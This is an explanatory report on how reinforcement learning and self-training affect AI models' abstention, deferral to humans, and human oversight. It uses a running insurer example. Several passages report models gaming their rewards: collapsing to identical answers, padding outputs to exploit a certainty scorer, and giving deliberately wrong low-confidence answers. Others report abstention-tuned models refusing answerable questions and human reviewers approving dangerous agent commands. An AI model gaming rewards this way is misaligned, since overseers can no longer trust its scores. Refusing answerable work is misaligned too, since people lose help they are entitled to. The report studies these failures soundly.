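In several experiments, reinforcement learning made models less likely to say that they did not know. One language model's refusal rate on unanswerable maths problems fell from 30% to 8%. Supervised training teaches a model to copy the answers in its training set, but *reinforcement learning* needs only a score for each answer the model writes. The model writes several answers to a question, a rule gives each one a score, called a *reward*, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

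The reward can discourage deferral in two ways. If it measures how much the model agrees with itself, or how certain it is, the model is in effect labelling its own answers, as the insurer's model does with accepted claims. If it comes from an outside answer key, the model isn't labelling its own answers, but it still learns to guess because "I don't know" usually earns no more than a wrong answer.

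### Majority vote as the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, on competition maths without an answer key. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Answers that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the others received 0.

This worked well at first. With each of the three training sets, average accuracy on three sets of new problems roughly doubled by its peak. For two of the training sets, that peak was about as high as after training with the correct answers.

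The remaining training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. Then accuracy collapsed, and the model's reward jumped at almost the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward without any mathematics, because 32 identical answers always agree. Training on an easier set collapsed similarly when the researchers continued beyond two passes through the data.

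If an insurer measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, a model that had started giving almost every claim the same answer would look almost certain each time, even though its answers no longer depended on the claims.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's favoured answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The insurer's theft claims show why. The model answers "pay" on them with probability *p* = 92%. With enough samples, "pay" wins almost every vote, so the average reward is simply *p*. Its slope with respect to the log-odds is

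*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.074 here and positive at any confidence below 100%. As with pseudo-labels, the model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

The same mechanism explains the early gains. Suppose the model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and scatters the rest over many different wrong answers. The right answer wins the vote, and training raises its share towards 100%. When a wrong answer is the most common, training instead removes the right answers the model used to give. Accuracy therefore rises if the most common answer is usually right.

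If problems didn't affect each other, accuracy would then level off near the accuracy of the original votes. But the model uses the same weights for all of them, and giving the same answer to every problem can be easier to learn than solving thousands of hard ones. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only 30 problems, it settled on an answer to each one and stayed accurate.

They also found ways to avoid or delay the collapse on DAPO. They could tell when to stop training by using correct answers for only 1% of the problems. Training was much more stable when they took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. It was also much more stable when they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, even when they picked these by how often the model's own answers agreed. That selection resembles a confidence threshold, and it held off the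 collapse through three passes over the data. This is good evidence that a threshold can protect accuracy when a model trains on its own labels, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence stays in line with its accuracy.

### Certainty as the reward

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards a model's certainty instead of using votes. *Self-certainty* is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and an even spread over all possible tokens. Intuitor raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a maths test from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with correct answers and training with a majority-vote reward each raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5%.

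When the researchers trained the model to increase its self-certainty directly, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Training stayed stable with Intuitor, which compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. The model gains nothing by becoming equally more certain of all its answers, because the average rises too.

The model trained with Intuitor separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model trained with correct answers, but it was also more certain overall. The better separation helps a deferring system. If the system kept its old threshold, though, it would also accept some wrong answers only because all the scores had gone up.

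The stability also depended on the training setup. With the original recipe, larger models collapsed at the very start of training, until the researchers simplified the prompt, made smaller updates and sampled more answers per problem. A closely related reward, for low entropy, left a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the same character whatever the question.

Two research groups got different results when they used the original model as a fixed judge. Shafayat's group trained on labels that the original model had produced in advance, and training was stable. Zhao and colleagues had the original model score self-certainty throughout training, and after about 100 steps the new model learned to exploit the score. It added an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. The likely explanation is that the new model could not influence labels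 recorded in advance, whereas the scorer judged whatever the new model wrote, so training could find text that scored well for the wrong reasons.

Within a single retraining round, the insurer's labels stay fixed, like the recorded votes. But the retrained model supplies the labels for the next round, so over many rounds the labels change with the model, as they did in the runs that collapsed.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

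Training for maths and programming commonly uses an outside answer key or program tests. A right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, a guess scores *q* on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" even when the chance of being right is only 5%.

Suppose the model tries a hard question eight times, says "I don't know" six times, and gives one right and one wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so it discourages each "I don't know" as much as the wrong answer.

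An answer key doesn't keep the model's probabilities calibrated either. "Pay" is right on 60% of the theft claims, so if the model answers "pay" with probability *p*, its expected reward is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*,

which is highest at 100%. In supervised training, the adjuster's labels would have brought the model's confidence down to 60%. As rewards, the same labels push it to certainty, because always giving the likelier answer is the best way to be right often. (This concerns how often the model gives an answer. A separately stated confidence could behave differently.)

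In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how such training affects refusals. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, telling the models each time to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. They then tested the models on questions without an answer, such as maths problems with a missing number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on a set of such problems written by people. The other models also refused less often, although refusals were fairly rare to begin with, as the models' starting rates averaged between 0 and about 20% over three test sets. Since the training contained no deliberately unanswerable questions, the models must have picked up the habit of guessing from ordinary ones.

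The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after training.

| Model | Maths, standard training | Maths, with 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
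| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed about 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. Accuracy on answerable questions usually fell by no more than 5 points, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on one small competition set.

This remedy is narrower than the refusal rates suggest. The models still got no reward for saying "I don't know" to a hard question that had an answer, so guessing remained the best policy. The reward taught them to recognise faulty questions, but a deferring system also has to defer on sound questions that are too hard for it. None of the answerable test questions was about general facts, so a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also have refused many factual questions it could have answered.

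*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, including ones with false premises, outdated facts or missing context. It includes tests of Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with an answer key. Together, these stages made the model more likely to abstain when it should, except on questions with missing context. However, the reinforcement learning stage on its own made abstention worse.

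That is more direct evidence than the study's best-known result, an average drop of 24% in abstention after training for reasoning. The two models behind that figure learned to reason by imitating written examples, so reinforcement learning on the models themselves didn't cause the drop. Their behaviour still matters for deferral because they often gave a definite final answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. A system that looked only at the answer would have missed that doubt.

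### Making mistakes cost something

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a target *t* in the prompt, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected reward for answering is then

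*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *q* is above *t*. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 and a mistake loses 10, so this is Chow's rule for an insurer whose reviews cost a tenth as much as its mistakes.

| Chance of being right | Reward for answering, no penalty | Reward for answering, 90% target | Reward for "I don't know" |
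|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −3 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −8.5 | 0 |

An earlier attempt to train one model for many targets had failed because the model behaved almost the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced this to a routine step in the training algorithm, which divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose half the model's answers to a question are wrong and half are "I don't know". With a 50% target the rewards are −1 and 0, and with a 90% target they are −9 and 0. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal for both targets. He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that a few huge penalties didn't dominate training.

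As the target for a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the highest target. A 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of only 0.1 points when all the questions were pooled, but by 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. The training questions came from maths and a reading task, so the model may not have learned to recognise gaps in its factual knowledge.

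The penalty also requires correct answers from outside the model, and the insurer has these only for deferred claims. If the database records the model's own "pay" as the correct answer to a theft claim, "pay" earns the full reward and no penalty. The model would learn that its answers on theft claims meet any target.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being well calibrated. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can game such rewards. One common choice, the *Brier score*, gives a penalty of (1 − *c*)² for a right answer with stated confidence *c* and *c*² for a wrong one. If the model would get a question right half the time, its best honest choice is to state 50% confidence, which gives a penalty of 0.25. But if it deliberately gives a wrong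 answer with a confidence near zero, it receives almost no penalty and is perfectly calibrated.

Adding a reward of 1 for each right answer fixes this. The honest attempt now earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while the deliberate mistake still earns about zero. But if the calibration penalty counts double, a deliberate mistake earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of gaming on practical datasets with rewards that allowed it, and found that rewards meeting their conditions resisted it. In the insurer's system, a model that gamed its reward this way would raise the deferral rate by sending adjusters many claims it could have decided correctly.

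### Newer models and abstention training

Getting better at answering doesn't seem to automatically make models better at saying they don't know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 language models on questions about Minecraft. Some questions were about items added after the cut-off date of the reference pages the models could search. A model that lacked the answer should have said so. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to how often models admitted they lacked an answer.

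Some newer models, including the Qwen3.5 family, often denied that the unfamiliar item existed. The older Qwen3 32B also did this when asked about copper horse armour, replying that the game had no such item, so it would give no protection. When models had no reference pages, letting them reason at length before answering made these denials more common. The longer reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. A claims model that did the same might refuse a claim under a new type of policy because it had not encountered that type before.

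Costs limited the choice of models. The test included small commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, responded that it lacked the answer on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three refused questions that other models answered correctly, and none clearly improved on the best trade-off ordinary models achieved between attempting answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones. This is closer to moving along the error–coverage curve than to lowering it. An insurer whose model already gives a usable confidence score could get a similar result by raising the threshold.

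## What can the remaining human decisions reveal about the cases the model kept?

Adjusters' decisions on deferred claims show how accurate the model is on those claims, but they reveal almost nothing about the claims it kept. The insurer can check the model's answers only on claims below the confidence threshold, so its records can show improvement after a retraining round that doubles the error rate above the threshold. The adjusters' accuracy can also change, which makes their decisions a less reliable guide even to the deferred claims.

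### A better record and twice the error rate

The insurer's model computes an answer for every claim, including those it defers, so the insurer can compare the model's answers on deferred claims with the adjuster's. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each month. The model is right on 475 of 500 routine claims, 320 of 400 repair claims and 65 of 100 water-damage claims. At first it accepts only the routine ones. A retraining round then raises its confidence on water damage above 90%, perhaps through spillover, without changing any of its answers.

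| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred claims | 500 | 400 |
| Model's accuracy on deferred claims | 77% | 80% |
| Accepted claims | 500 | 600 |
| Wrong accepted answers | 25 | 60 |
| Accepted error rate | 5% | 10% |

The insurer's records don't contain the last two rows. The model is still right on 860 of the 1,000 claims, but the other figures all look like progress because fewer claims need an adjuster and the model agrees with the adjuster more often on those that do. The model was least accurate on water damage, so when those claims crossed the threshold from deferred to accepted, its accuracy rose on the claims still deferred and fell on the accepted ones.

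De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the problem in terms of what a model learns from such records. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *X* the recorded facts of a case, and *D* = 1 a decision that allows somebody to observe the outcome. The aim is to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), but the records only support an estimate of

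P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1).

A court that refuses bail, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. For the insurer, *D* = 1 means the model deferred the claim.

### Why a strict threshold breaks the overlap condition

Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. If adjusters review one water-damage claim in 20, each reviewed claim counts as 20. In general, the weight is 1 / P(*D* = 1 | *x*), where *x* stands for the facts of the case. This requires *overlap* (also called positivity), which means that every kind of case has some chance of review:

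P(*D* = 1 | *x*) > 0 for every *x*.

With a strict threshold, this probability is 1 below 90% confidence and 0 above it. The weight for an accepted claim would be 1/0, which is undefined, and no accepted claim has a human review to weight.

The correction also requires reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same recorded facts to be alike. Human decisions often violate this condition, because a judge may notice something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. A confidence threshold satisfies it, because the model computes its confidence from the recorded facts alone. The insurer's only problem is therefore a lack of overlap, but it affects every accepted claim.

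Labels from before the insurer introduced the model cover all kinds of claims. The insurer can test a new model on any of these labels it kept out of training, but the test becomes less informative as new claims differ more from the old ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert judgement where outcomes are missing. They studied 83,311 reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data show whether a child went into care within two years only for the reports they investigated. The researchers estimated how likely workers were to investigate each report, and where that chance was below 5%, they used the workers' decision as the label. They assumed that experts who consistently make the same decision on a kind of case are usually right.

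On the real data this made little difference, partly because the workers confidently dismissed few reports. In a version with partly invented labels, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on reports the workers had confidently and correctly dismissed. Testing the model only on investigated reports didn't reveal this failure.

The insurer's mixed design also fills in missing labels with the decisions already made, but those decisions came from the model. Agreement among many call workers is some evidence that they are right, whereas a model that answers "pay" on every theft claim may be repeating one mistake.

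*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* works out what different records can show about the benefit of deferral. If the evaluator has the model's answers on deferred cases as well as the human ones, the average benefit on those cases is

(human accuracy) − (model accuracy).

If the records contain only the answer the system used, the evaluator can compare cases on either side of the threshold. Suppose adjusters are right on 94% of claims just below 90% confidence, and the model is right on 88% of claims just above it. If both accuracies change smoothly with confidence, deferring to an adjuster improves accuracy by about 6 points at the threshold. This comparison provides little evidence about claims at 99% confidence, and somebody still has to check the model's answers just above the threshold.

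The paper mentions an earlier method that assumes a system withholds answers partly at random, and calls that assumption impractical for deferring systems. A random audit would add the required randomness without changing the threshold for the other claims.

### A deferral rule trained only on deferred cases

Some systems learn when to defer from the same one-sided data. In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) passed texts through three models of increasing cost: a simple statistical classifier, the small language model BERT, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which served as the expert. Whenever a text reached GPT-3.5, its answer became a training label for the two smaller models.

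The same answers trained the deferral rule. For each smaller model, a separate network used the model's probabilities to estimate whether that model's answer would differ from GPT-3.5's. If the estimate was above 0.5, the text moved on to the next model. This network trained only on texts that had reached GPT-3.5. If BERT was confidently wrong about a new kind of text and the network accepted the answer, there was no GPT-3.5 label to correct either BERT or the network.

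To speed up learning, the system also sent some texts straight to GPT-3.5 at random, with a probability that shrank over time. This provides overlap at the start, but it may not last. Suppose the probability begins at 10% and falls by 1% of its current value after each text. The system would then make about ten random referrals, however long it ran, and the chance of another after the first 1,000 texts would be less than 1 in 2,000. Overlap would still hold formally, because the probability never reaches zero, but a new kind of text that appeared later would almost certainly get no random check.

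In the experiments, the system still worked well. On film reviews, GPT-3.5 answered all of the first 160 texts but only about 30% by the time 4,000 had arrived, and the system's accuracy stayed close to that of GPT-3.5. When the task was to check forum posts for hate speech, the smaller models eventually handled more than 90% of texts, and the system was right on 82.7%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-3.5 alone. The drop in deferral was largely justified in both cases, and the smaller models never trained on their own answers.

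Nie and colleagues could establish this because their test sets had correct labels for every text. They also held back all reviews of comedies until the last third of the stream, and average accuracy hardly changed. That average covers the whole stream, so a temporary drop on the comedies might not show in it. Reviewers praise comedies in much the same words as other films, so this was a mild test of how the system handles an unfamiliar kind of case.

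### When the expert's accuracy changes

A deferring system's information about its expert's accuracy can also become outdated. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* tests a policy that compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's current chance. During training, the policy gets the expert's result, right or wrong, on each case. In use, it gets this result only for cases it deferred, and between deferrals it keeps the last one.

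The main experiment used sequences of 50 small photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. One annotator was nearly perfect, then declined sharply; one had a brief lapse; and one declined more gradually. The table shows the combined accuracy of model and expert.

| Deferral policy | Sharp decline | Brief lapse | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
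| Ignores changes over time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Uses time and results on deferred cases | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Uses time but gets no results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The policy gained up to 3.3 points, almost all of it from learning in advance when each expert tended to get worse. Results on deferred cases added less than half a point. They helped somewhat more when the expert departed from the expected pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

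An organisation is unlikely to know in advance when its adjusters will lapse, so it would depend more on the results. The paper warns that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. In the earlier invented model, whose calibrated confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, such a policy defers 90% of claims when it estimates the adjuster's accuracy at 95%. If a bad week lowers the estimate to 55%, it defers only 10%, so evidence that the adjuster has recovered arrives at a ninth of the rate. Deferrals could stay low for a long time even though the model is no more confident than before.

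The paper suggests deferring occasionally just to collect feedback. Someone still has to check the adjuster's decisions, because a decision alone doesn't show whether it was right.

Human accuracy can change a lot, but how often it does depends on the work. According to the paper, a study of 197 radiologists found that the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Of 2,571 people who labelled simple photographs, only 18 were more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first.

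### What reviewers learn about a deferral

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people review. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied a system that decides whether camera-trap photographs contain an animal. On the labelled photographs used to set up the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. The researchers then recruited 198 people online to label photographs that the model had deferred. These people were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The two groups aren't directly comparable, and the researchers chose the second set of photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. But the gap is large enough to show that an adjuster's past accuracy on ordinary claims may be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones.

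Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 with each of four kinds of message. Participants were 58.4% accurate when they learned nothing about the model's decision and 61.9% accurate when they learned only that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph.

Showing people the model's answer made them less accurate on average. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions. When the model was right, its answer helped, but less than its wrong answers hurt. People already tended to agree with its correct answers, so its wrong answers could change more of their responses.

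Retraining can inflate the model's confidence even when every label comes from a person, because it moves that confidence towards the rate at which people agree with the model. The paper's figures imply that participants agreed with the model on about 58% of photographs when they didn't see its answer and about 65% when they did. The model was right on 50%, so training on these labels would make it overconfident by about 8 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second.

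Confidence of 65% is still far below a 90% threshold, but a smaller bias could matter for cases closer to it. Suppose the model is right on 85% of storm claims. If the adjuster accepts all its correct answers and a third of its mistakes, the two agree on 90% of the claims. Training on the adjuster's labels would then raise the model's confidence to the threshold, even without pseudo-labels. The insurer would record 90% accuracy on these claims, because it measures accuracy by agreement with the adjuster.

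Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, although their other results differed.

### Suggested labels

Suggested answers can also improve human labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to classify tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. One group worked without suggestions. Another received suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. For the third group, the model also retrained on each student's own answers during the second round.

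On tweets with known expert labels, students' accuracy was 71% without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the retrained one. But these tweets came from the same 200 used to build the model, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them for the fixed-model group and 94% for the retrained-model group. The test therefore shows that students benefited from good suggestions, but gives little evidence of whether they could spot bad ones. On expert-labelled tweets kept out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time.

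The students' behaviour on new tweets is more reassuring. They accepted 73% of the fixed model's suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't become less critical as they worked. With the retrained model, the rate went from 68% to 69%. Some students accepted far more suggestions than others, though, and the one who accepted the most in the second round had a model that differed relatively little from the original. Beck and colleagues found no general increase in bias, but each student labelled only 200 tweets.

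They also removed one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. If an adjuster worked like that, the insurer would have many answers labeled as human that came from the model. The insurer could detect this only if it recorded review times or checked some of the adjuster's decisions.

### Does attention fade?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when they must take over. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would follow its plan. Other studies they cite link prolonged AI use to weaker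 critical thinking and lower vigilance.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training produces more such summaries. Approval would then rise while review got worse. This is a position paper that draws together other people's studies, and it doesn't test the loop. It also proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch.

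Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind. In Claude Code, an AI agent writes and runs software and can ask the user to approve each action. The researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

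An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. The company was arguing for making this check its new default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the decline within sessions is direct evidence that people can pay less attention as approvals accumulate.

It doesn't follow that reviewers get worse when referrals become rarer. The testers had to approve a long series of mostly harmless actions, whereas an adjuster in a deferring system gets fewer claims, selected because they are doubtful. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may look more closely at rarer, more substantial decisions. However, these figures don't show how often users are right to object.

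Another comparison in the announcement also has a selective labels problem, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This gap may not hold for all sessions if the safety systems flag the two kinds differently.

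### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Data on Claude Code use suggest that oversight doesn't simply fade with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

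One plausible explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for problems. Unlike a decision on a deferred case, an interruption concerns something the agent had already started to do on its own, so it gives some information about the cases the model kept. The insurer gets no similar information about its accepted claims unless adjusters can watch them and step in.

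Counting interruptions still doesn't measure the error rate. Users interrupt when they notice something, so mistakes that look like good work aren't counted, and some interruptions only add information or change the task. Long-term users may also differ from people who gave up after a few sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of Anthropic's report, says that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Part of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from users changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

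Anthropic interprets the gradual change as growing trust and argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Among the company's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Like a falling deferral rate, this drop could mean that the agent needed less correction or that users noticed fewer of its mistakes. Only checking the actions they let pass could show which explanation is right.

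## What happens when a whole decision system is retrained on its own decisions?

No published study seems to have retrained a deferring system on its own accepted outputs over several rounds while tracking its deferral rate. The closest evidence comes mostly from simulations of similar systems, and the results are mixed. A hospital model got worse when its false alarms were recorded as deaths, but a ship detector that started with few human labels improved by training on its own answers.

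### Deferral rates over time

Most research on deferral doesn't study systems that are retrained as a whole on their own decisions. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), early methods learned when to defer from a fixed set of labelled cases. The paper's own system keeps learning after deployment from human feedback on the cases it defers. This feedback changes only the deferral rule, not the language model that supplies the answers, so retraining can't inflate that model's confidence.

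The camera-trap system in Gorongosa trained on its accepted answers for only one round, and it deferred the same share of images afterwards as before.

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* predicts that its classifier will send fewer documents to a judge model as it learns from the judge's labels. Its main test was one round of retraining on news articles. The starting classifier was right on 66.1% of test articles and passed 41% of another 800 to the judge. Training on the judge's labels for the articles it passed on raised its accuracy to 71.8%. The classifier never trained on its own accepted answers, so any later fall in deferrals would have a sounder basis than in the insurer's system.

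*Bootstrapping Self-Supervised Learning of Binary Classification Using Error Bounds* (Duan, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of a deferral rate over time. It describes a robot that puts parts into a fixture and checks whether each one is in place. The robot can measure the part's height, which always gives the right answer but takes about five seconds, or predict the answer from the forces during insertion. When the prediction's confidence is too low, the robot measures the height and adds the result to its training data.

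The system gets its confidence by counting earlier insertions with similar forces. From these it calculates a cautious lower limit, called the Wilson score, on how often their most common result would be right. If all *n* of them had the same result, the limit is

*n* / (*n* + *z*²),

where a larger *z* makes the system more cautious. With *z* = 1.645 and a threshold of 90%, the system needs 25 matching insertions before it skips the height check.

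Duan and colleagues replayed 1,503 recorded insertions in 30 random orders. At this setting, the system checked every part at first but only about 10% of them by the end. Of the answers it gave without a check, 3.6% were false positives, meaning it accepted a badly placed part. That is well within the 10% limit, so most of the drop in checking was justified. The random order also kept conditions constant during the test, which made the task easier.

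Of the robot's accepted answers, only false positives that stopped the production line became labels. If the robot had stored every accepted answer as a label, each would have counted as another matching insertion. Another 27 would have raised the limit from 90% to 95% without any height checks, and similar insertions with too few checked neighbours would also have started to pass.

### False alarms that become recorded deaths

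*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a system that learns from its own mistakes as if they were correct. The paper defines *error amplification* as the decline in performance that follows when a model's errors corrupt later labels and retraining reinforces those errors. In its example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the hospital records a death, so the next training run counts the wrong prediction as correct.

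*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on such effects, calls this an *outcome feedback loop* because the decision changes what happens. The insurer's case is a *model feedback loop*, in which the training data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. An expert could still reopen a theft claim and work out the right answer, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have lived.

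In the simulation, *y* is 1 if the patient would have died anyway and 0 if not. The recorded label is

- 1 if *y* = 1,
- 1 with probability *p* if *y* = 0 but the model predicts death,
- 0 otherwise.

Adam and colleagues set *p* to 1 in almost all their experiments, so every false alarm was recorded as a death. They deliberately chose this worst case, in which the system is fully automated and no doctor overrules it. In the insurer's mixed design, errors in both directions can become labels, but only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

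To see how the worst case affects the records, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward would die anyway. The model predicts 70 of those deaths and wrongly predicts death for 171 (19%) of the other 900 patients.

| | Judged by what would have happened | Judged by the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 271 |
| Share of deaths that the model predicted | 70% | 89% |
| Share of predicted deaths that were right | 29% | 100% |
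| Share of survivors wrongly flagged | 19% | 0% |

The hospital's records show no false alarms from the model. Adam and colleagues warn that a model's performance on such labels can look stable, or even improve, while its real performance falls. They could measure the real performance because they had flipped the labels themselves and kept the originals.

Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers trained models on patients from 1996 to 1998 to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours, then retrained them every year and tested them on the following year's patients, up to 2019. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier simulation on the same kind of data, in which the false positive rate grew uncontrollably with repeated updates if clinicians always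 followed the model. A review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), describes a MIMIC-IV study in which this rate could rise even while the AUROC looked stable.

### Threshold, model size and human correction

The hospital models deteriorated faster when they produced more false alarms. Developers often choose the score above which a model predicts death by maximising *F1*, a measure that balances missed deaths against false alarms. On the hospital data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.09 by accepting a slightly lower F1 at the start. In the invented ward, that would reduce the number of survivors wrongly recorded as deaths from 171 to 81.

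After 2002, the models with the lower rate performed better on average, with both the small and the large network. With the large network, they eventually had a better F1 too, even though the competing method chose a new cut-off at every update to maximise F1. Judging cut-offs only by their results on the day of deployment therefore meant preferring the one that did more damage later.

The researchers also compared five models, from logistic regression (the simplest) to a network with four hidden layers. At an initial false positive rate of 0.1, size made no clear difference. At 0.2, logistic regression deteriorated much less than the larger networks, which had enough capacity to fit the wrong labels. With clean labels, the largest network did better than logistic regression once it had enough data. An insurer that chose its model using only expert-checked claims might therefore pick the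 one that would deteriorate most when retrained on its own mistakes. Regularisation substantially reduced the damage to the largest network.

Human correction helped more than the number of corrected errors would suggest. In one comparison, two models produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update. One had a false positive rate of 0.2, but only half its errors became labels, as if people had caught the rest. The other had a rate of 0.1, and nobody corrected its errors. The model with human correction deteriorated considerably less.

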